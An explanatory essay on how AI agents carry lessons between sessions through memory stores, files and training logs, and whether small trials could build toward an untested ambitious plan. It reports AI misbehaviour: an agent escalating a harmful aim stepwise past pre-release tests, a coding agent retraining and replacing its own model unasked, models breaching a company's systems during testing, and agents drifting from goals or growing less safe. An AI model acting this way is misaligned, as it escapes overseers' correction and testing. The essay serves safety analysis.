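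The weak point is the assumption about x. An agent's input includes the opening prompt and everything the agent reads during a session, such as files, web pages and database entries. Anything an earlier session wrote can therefore change x if a later session reads it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide to its Managed Agents service for developers, confirms that by default the agent's state is lost when a session ends and the next session starts afresh. It then explains how to give the agent a folder that persists between sessions.

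### Notes and working files

Claude Code starts every session with an empty context window and then loads notes from earlier sessions into it. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude saves facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, decisions about the project, and where to find outside information. An index file lists the notes. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, into the next session's context, and Claude opens the longer notes when it needs them.

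Claude leaves out of its notes anything it can work out from the code, including how it fixed particular bugs. The notes are therefore mostly about the project and its owner, and contain little that would make Claude a better programmer on other projects. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until Claude or the user removes them, so a wrong conclusion can remain in the notes after the transcript that would have exposed it is gone.

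An agent can also leave lessons in its ordinary working files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, another guide for developers, recommends using the first session of a long software project to create a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any start-up script. The agent reads these files at the start of each later session and updates the log before the session ends. The guide advises marking a feature as complete only after a full test, because the agent will rely on the log in the next session.

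An agent can reuse a lesson saved in code even if the code doesn't explain it. Suppose an agent spends an hour discovering that a supplier's website rejects rapid requests, and adds a two-second pause to its script. In the next session, it can run the script successfully without knowing why the pause is there. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user gives Gemini a task, it may work on a remote computer, where it saves notes and code that it can use in later chats. Users have to delete these files separately from their chat history.

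Such files can carry information between sessions even when nobody intends it, as the version history did in Anthropic's internal tests.

### A store shared by many copies

Several agents can share one memory store. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells a group of coding agents called Copilot. One writes code, another reviews changes, and a third works from the command line. They share what they learn about a project (GitHub, 2026).

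In its example, the reviewing agent sees an experienced programmer update a version number in three places: the client software, the server and the documentation. The agent saves a rule that the three numbers must match, along with the file and line of each. When a coding agent later changes one of the numbers, it sees the rule and updates the other two. If a less experienced programmer changes only one, the reviewing agent points out the omission, so the lesson passes from one programmer to another through the agents' memory.

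Before using a memory, an agent is supposed to check the lines of code that the memory cites. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent saves a corrected version. If the memory is still accurate and useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub tested this by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents caught the contradictions in every test case.

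This is a good way to handle outdated notes, but only if the lesson is easy to check. An agent can quickly see whether three version numbers match, but it can't check strategic advice, such as "try several approaches before choosing one", by looking up a line of code.

GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For the reviewing agent, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without. The test was large enough that both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

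The 7-point gain in merged changes is some of the most direct evidence that commercial agents improve through experience, because it comes from real work and has a proper comparison group. But the agents can use each memory only in the project where they formed it, so the result shows better knowledge of particular projects rather than general skill.

Other companies report much larger gains with less evidence. Anthropic quotes the retailer Rakuten as saying that agents with memory made 97% fewer errors on their first pass. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how Rakuten counted the errors or which agents it used for comparison. Agents that repeat a narrow set of tasks could plausibly eliminate most of their recurring errors, but they might still improve little or not at all on new tasks.

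### Training logs and human editors

Companies can also use records of sessions to train later models. Google trains its generative models on users' saved Gemini chats if the "Keep activity" setting is on. Human reviewers read some chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not train on content from business or education accounts.

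An agent can learn from a stored log only if someone trains a model on it or puts its contents into a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company normally keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, but later sessions would not learn from those records just because they were stored.

The people who use an agent remember its failures too. Claude Code reads an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, that people usually write. Anthropic advises adding to it when Claude repeats a mistake or when users retype a correction from the last session. This works much like Reflexion, except that a person diagnoses the failure and writes the reflection. An organization can also install one file on all its employees' computers, so a correction prompted by one failure can reach everyone's sessions.

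Companies sell automatic memory partly to replace editing prompts by hand. Anthropic reports that Netflix's agents now carry over insights and human corrections from earlier sessions without these manual updates. Turning the memory off would slow this learning, but people could still edit the prompts.

### Many attempts within one session

A session can include several attempts. If an agent makes ten attempts in the same session, starting that session from a blank state doesn't erase anything between the first and the tenth.

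Context windows are now large enough to hold many short attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Fable 5.1 and for the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a million tokens as standard for Gemini.

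If each attempt at a task takes 20,000 tokens, Astra can read the complete records of 46 attempts before making the next one, which is more attempts than agents made in either of the game benchmarks. The number falls quickly for longer tasks. A single play of Earthborne Rangers fills the context window several times, so no current model can hold the complete record of even one play.

A session can also continue after its context window fills up, because the harness can summarize older material. It can also clear bulky tool results that the agent can fetch again, while keeping a record of the requests, as Anthropic describes in a guide to managing context. Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens, according to Anthropic, and the newer Fable 5.2 can work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days.

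Fable 5.2 can also direct more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that a lead agent starts to do parts of its work. In Claude Code, subagents usually start without the lead agent's saved notes, but the lead agent can still learn from what they do. If a thousand subagents each tried a different approach and sent back a 900-token report, all the reports would fit in a million-token window. The lead agent could then choose the next thousand approaches using the results of the first thousand.

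Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for this kind of work, in which the agent measures a result, tries a change and measures again. An agent could learn from practice in such a loop, but trial and error alone can also improve the result, so a better result doesn't show that the agent has become better at choosing what to try. The narrow exploration in the board game suggests that it may not.

### What products remember by default

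Whether an agent starts blank depends on the product and sometimes on the customer's plan. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes memory of past chats as on by default, and Popular Science reports the same of ChatGPT. GitHub first offered Copilot's shared memory only to customers who turned it on. Two months later, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that it would be on by default for those two individual plans, but company plans still need an administrator to allow it. OpenAI's *Memories*, the guide to memory in Codex, describes the feature as off by default.

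| Product | Memory between sessions | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Correct or delete memories, use a temporary chat, or turn memory off |
| Gemini app | On by default in the UK launch | Edit the memory summary, delete chats, or turn memory off |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | On by default | Edit or delete the files, or turn memory off |
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | On by default | Delete entries; unused ones expire after 28 days |
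| GitHub Copilot, company plans | Off until an administrator allows it | The same, and individual users can opt out |
| Codex | Off until the user turns it on | Separate switches for saving and using memories |
| Claude Managed Agents | Off until the developer attaches a store | Read-only access, change history, restoring old versions, deletion |
| Claude through Anthropic's programming interface | Off until the developer adds the memory tool and storage | The developer controls the storage |

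Codex's separate switches let users allow a session to use earlier lessons without adding its own. Users can also exclude from memory any session that searched the web or used certain outside tools. This should make it harder for a malicious web page to plant a false lesson that affects later sessions.

Managed Agents offers the most detailed controls. Agents can write to an attached store by default, but a developer can make it read-only, and the file system then rejects any writes. Every change to a memory creates a separate version that shows who made the change and when, although the service may delete old versions after 30 days. Developers can also remove sensitive text from old versions without erasing the record that a change took place. With dreaming, users can choose to review changes to the memory before they take effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude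 agents ‘dream’* (2026).

A session can't save its own lessons to a read-only store, but it can still use lessons that other agents or people put there. The change history helps a developer trace a bad note to its source, but someone first has to notice that the note is bad, which could be difficult when a store can hold 10,000 notes.

Deleting a chat also does not always remove all the data from it. A saved memory in ChatGPT can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so OpenAI advises users to delete both. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. And if a company has already trained a model on a chat, deleting the chat does not remove what the model learned from it.

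### One agent, many copies and successive models

An agent can learn across sessions by reading its own notes. Copies of an agent can learn from one another through a shared store, even if no copy does the same job twice. A later model can learn from an earlier model's sessions if the developer trains it on the logs.

A strictly blank start, with no memory store and no leftover files, blocks the first two of these unless people carry the lessons over by hand. It does not block training on logs, because a company can record sessions that began blank and train the next model on them. It also does not affect what an agent learns within a session.

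Copies of an agent that share what they learn can accumulate experience much faster than a single agent. If a hundred copies each attempt a task once a day and save their lessons for the others, every copy can start the second day with lessons from a hundred attempts. A single agent working at the same pace would need more than three months to collect as many. Mistakes spread just as fast, so the shopping routine that made one agent click endlessly through search results would do more damage if many copies shared it. GitHub limits this risk by confining each memory to one project and deleting those that agents stop using.

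Learning through successive models is slower, because a lesson has to wait for the next round of training and may have little influence among all the other data. But the developer can test the new model before anyone uses it. Notes that agents collect after release don't get this test, so a safety test of a model with an empty memory store may miss what the model can do after copies of it have added notes for six months. Testers could reduce this gap by also testing the model with memory stores that agents have filled over long use.

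Starting an agent's sessions from a blank state is mostly a deployment choice. GitHub turned on memory by default in Copilot without having to change the underlying models, and a Claude Code user can turn memory off with one setting. Keeping the weights fixed during use is also a choice, but the cost of training and the risk of forgetting make it harder to change.

A company that wanted its agents to start each session from a blank state would have to turn off memory, reset the agents' working files and any other systems they can change, and stop its staff from adding lessons to the prompts. Few customers are likely to want this, since they would have to correct the same mistakes every time.

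## Could lessons from small trials add up to a plan never tried before?

Lessons from small trials could in principle add up to a plan never tried before, but only if they improve an agent's chance at the final, untested step. Current agents show little transfer of that kind. However, they have become much better at keeping to one aim through a long job, which weakens one older reason for doubt. Learning after release is also a problem for safety testing, even if no agent ever completes such a plan.

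### The incremental escalation argument

An agent could try to predict how an ambitious plan will turn out before acting. Prediction is least reliable for a plan without precedent, because the model's training data contain no record of anything similar and the outcome may depend on how thousands of people react. The agent might still carry out such a plan through incremental escalation, in which it tries a small version, keeps what works, and repeats it on a somewhat larger scale.

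Suppose an agent runs an online shop and wants to try a kind of promotion that no shop has offered. It can't predict how a million customers will respond, so it makes the offer to a hundred and finds out which wording sells. It uses that wording with a thousand, discovers that the warehouse can't keep up, fixes that, and goes on to ten thousand. By the time it reaches a million, most parts of the plan have worked on a smaller scale, and the agent has never had to predict more than one step ahead. An agent could pursue a harmful aim in the same way, and a test before release might show only that it couldn't yet carry out the full plan.

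The argument depends on five conditions. The agent's experience has to persist from one trial to the next, and the feedback has to be prompt and informative. Each step has to resemble the last. The agent also has to survive its failures and keep the same aim.

### The sceptic's reply

Sceptics answer that current agents don't accumulate the skill the last step would need. Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as tidying transcripts, and found that they never improved the way a human employee would.

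Patel compares the models to saxophone students. One student tries the instrument, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play a difficult piece. No student will play well on the first try, however good the notes become. If Patel is right, an agent that has run fifty small promotions will have long notes about them but will be hardly any better at running a large one.

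A language model already has some skill at most of what people ask it to do, which weakens the analogy with a beginner. A trained saxophonist can make good use of a written reminder that the second passage is faster than it looks. The experiments on memory fit the comparison with a trained player better, since stored notes helped agents a good deal on familiar kinds of task and hardly at all on unfamiliar ones. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest where the last step needs a skill the model lacks.

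### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much depends on the last step. Suppose a plan has five stages. The agent can try each of the first four up to ten times, with a 30% chance of success on each try, but it gets only one try at the fifth. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^k]⁴ × q

where p is the chance of success on each early try, k is the number of tries allowed, and q is the chance of success at the last stage. With ten tries, the agent passes any one early stage about 97% of the time, and all four about 89% of the time. If nothing it learned helps with the last stage, q is also 30%, and the plan succeeds about 27% of the time. If practice has raised q to 70%, the plan succeeds about 62% of the time.

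| Effect of practice (invented numbers) | Chance at the last stage | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| The early stages become certain, but nothing transfers | 30% | 30% |
| The lessons transfer to the last stage | 70% | 62% |
| The lessons mislead the agent at the last stage | 15% | 13% |

Perfecting all four early stages adds only about 3 percentage points, while transfer to the untested stage adds about 36. The first gain is small because ten tries had already made success in those stages likely. When an agent can retry, more attempts can make up for a lack of skill, so the early stages show little about whether it has learned anything.

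The outcome in the last row could also happen. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, agents that had learned to beat one opponent did worse against a new one than agents that started fresh. Similarly, a promotion that worked on loyal customers could mislead the shop's agent about how other customers would respond.

The example also assumes that every early try has the same independent chance of success, but real failures often share a cause. If the promotion is illegal in the country where the shop operates, ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

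### Persistence, feedback and resemblance

Persistence is the easiest condition to meet, since many products already keep notes between sessions. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a case much longer than most experiments, in which an agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. Its weights never changed, but its early notes affected what it did later. However, it referred about two dozen matters to a person, and people had already shown that the result was possible.

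Useful feedback is a harder condition to meet, and feedback tends to get worse as the scale grows. The shop can learn within a day whether a hundred customers liked an offer, but it might need a year to find out whether a national campaign has damaged its reputation. Larger trials also cost more, so the agent can afford fewer of them. Patel points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that if a task takes two hours, an agent in training has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. The agents that learned fastest in the game experiments had short episodes and consistent feedback, which the last stages of an ambitious plan usually lack.

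The most doubtful condition is that each step resembles the last, because a large step may differ from a small one in more than size. Competitors will ignore an offer to a hundred customers but may match an offer to a million. The shop's agent can't learn from its early trials how competitors respond, because none of them responded. Smaller steps would help if competitors reacted a little more each time, but not if they did nothing until the shop became a threat and then all cut their prices in the same week.

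An agent might still handle such a surprise if practice had taught it a more general skill, such as noticing when a plan has stopped working. There is little evidence of this so far. Ou and Burnham's first results in the board game showed no improvement, and they concluded that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training covered. Newer models have since improved at that game, but only by practicing the same game. In *Continual-ARC*, notes and saved programs barely helped with puzzles whose rules were new to the agent.

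### Do agents keep the same aim?

An agent that forgets what its small trials are for won't build on them to attempt something larger. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, uses "coherence" to mean an agent's ability to keep its actions consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Agents used to be poor at this. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing goals, and followed them over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift from the original goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure.

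Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a portfolio for an imaginary fund and has instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages press it to reduce emissions instead. No stock serves both goals. The measure is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that serve the rival goal) / total budget

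An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, the old model GPT-4o-mini drifted, while drift stayed at or very near zero for GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

The same models did much worse when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues gave each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning copied GPT-4o-mini's behavior and usually drifted further. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

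Another version of the test comes closer to escalation, because the agent had to finish a preliminary phase and then return to its main aim. It had to reduce emissions until it passed a threshold, then switch to profit without a reminder. The newer models noticed the threshold, and most switched successfully, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often didn't switch completely. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step preliminary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks already held.

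An agent can also keep pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal after an agent had done 15 steps of its own work, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one. So an agent running a series of trials over many sessions could stray from its goal if one session leaves a misleading record, or keep pursuing a goal that nobody wants any more. The results varied between runs and differed in a simulated emergency room, and these models are now about a year old.

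The newest models appear better at keeping to a goal. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents running on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 build browser games from an empty folder. A typical game took about three to eight hours and around a thousand tool calls. In the development logs, agents rarely lost track of the goal, but even the best set-up scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified.

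The harness may explain part of the improvement. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent that kept its plans in an external store managed by ordinary program code. The agent never abandoned a plan when it had the store, but when the store was removed, it departed from the plan the full system would have followed at essentially every step. The test covered one game with three runs per version, one of which gave no usable measurement. The results suggest that a simple record of commitments can keep an agent on its plan, but that persistence isn't enough for success, since the agent never completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

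Agents' errors may also become less consistent in long runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a part that stays the same from run to run and a part that varies. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of error that varied. In the worked example, an agent can usually recover from random errors at the first four stages by trying again, but a random error at the fifth ruins the plan.

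Whether an agent keeps an aim also depends on the aim. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke some instructions much more readily than others, and identified the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. A model with good values might therefore be less likely to stick to a harmful aim that someone gave it. But Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

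According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no general criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal. Agents are supposed to revise their subgoals as they work, so testers can't treat every change of direction as drift from the goal.

### Training as a substitute for practice

Patel's critics mostly accept that models learn poorly on the job, but disagree about how long that will last and how much it matters. In a reply posted below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could let a model learn the same way. Current models are worse than people at judging their own results and need many more examples, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already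 shrinking.

Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In reply, a writer of the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that AI that automates research would speed up the work on learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel that the problem is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

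Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a more basic objection: models may not need to learn on the job at all. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that broad training, plus what a model learns within its context window, might be enough for AI to surpass people at most work. For example, he says a new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can simply read it. He also thinks the safety risks he has written about could all arrive without continual learning, although Anthropic is working on continual learning too. He has a commercial interest in the current approach succeeding, but recent results in mathematics and programming make his claim hard to dismiss.

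If the agent gets its practice in training, incremental escalation matters less. Suppose the agent in the worked example had a 70% chance at every stage from the start. It would almost certainly pass the first four stages, and the plan would succeed about 70% of the time even if the agent learned nothing during use. Testers would at least have a chance of finding the ability before release, since it would already exist.

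Patel questioned this reliance on training two months before the interview, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that a whole industry builds practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that companies would hardly need to do this if models were close to learning such skills for themselves. Amodei answers in the interview that the environments are meant to produce general ability, much as training on a broad range of text did for earlier models. The small published experiments support Patel's view, since training on one environment raised agents' scores in others by only about three points on average. But the leading companies train on far more varied tasks and don't publish comparable figures.

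Notes may also become good enough to replace changes to the weights. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, describes the argument that large context windows and good retrieval could make this possible, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. An agent could then build up skill in a folder of text files, which would make incremental escalation easier.

### Failed trials as warnings

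An agent that escalates in small steps will usually fail many times before it succeeds, and each failure gives people a chance to notice. In the worked example, an agent that reaches the fifth stage has failed about eight times on average. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of ending the series, because the agent runs out of money or people step in. The chance that the whole plan succeeds then falls from 62% to about 29%, even with good transfer. If each failure has a 30% chance of ending the series, the plan's chance of success falls to about 8%.

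This is a serious weakness in the escalation argument, at least for harmful plans. A plan that an agent could carry out without smaller trials first would give no such warning. But a warning is useful only if someone records the failure, understands what it means and acts on it.

Even when people notice warning signs, they may lack the time to investigate them all. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats the breach as evidence that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during testing. It also describes testers struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing.

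### What learning after release means for safety tests

Ou and Burnham warn that if an AI system learned while in use, its dangerous abilities would be harder to find before release. In the worked example, a tester who gave a new agent many attempts at the fifth stage would measure a success rate of 30%. That figure would be correct at the time, but the agent's success rate would be much higher once it had practised.

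The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes safety test results as having a half-life. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as it works. The assistant learns about security flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, so it gradually refuses less. After six months, its safety test report no longer describes the system accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

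The Oxford article applies this only to changes in the weights. It treats notes as a smaller problem because people can delete a harmful one. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, also applies it to notes. Two copies of the same model that work for different users will collect different memories, so a single test at release can't cover both.

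Experiments support the broader view. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that stored experience from harmless household tasks. The agents became less safe almost immediately, and none returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. People could still have wiped these agents' memories, but they would first have had to notice the decline.

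An agent's goals could change along with its abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers choose training tasks carefully, whereas an agent that learns while in use will learn from whatever its job rewards. It compares such an agent to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. An agent might also reconsider its goals, save its conclusions and pass them to other copies through a shared memory. These are arguments rather than findings. The risks are smaller if the updates are limited in size and written in readable text.

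The obvious response is to test more often. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel suggests that governments inspect models monthly or quarterly, because the moment between training and release will lose its special importance. He uses this to argue against setting safety rules in law now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, and automatic retesting whenever the model changes too much from the version that passed. It also warns that a system that learns from everything will learn from its tests too.

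Testing a model before release does not cover every risk. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such tests do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or while its developer uses it internally. The model that is running may also differ from the one developers tested. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which a coding agent retrained and replaced its own model without being asked.

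Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as what it can do at the start. Developers would let copies of an agent learn from many different sequences of experience in a closed environment, and record how often the copies developed dangerous abilities or habits. After release, they would use these records to predict how each copy would develop. In the worked example, developers would let the agent practise the first four stages safely, then measure its chance of succeeding at the fifth.

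Such a test would be much more informative than testing only a new agent. It may still miss some changes, because a system's actions affect what it experiences next, and small early differences could grow. It also requires a realistic version of the last stage. If nobody has tried the plan, testers may be no better at building that version than the agent was at predicting the outcome.
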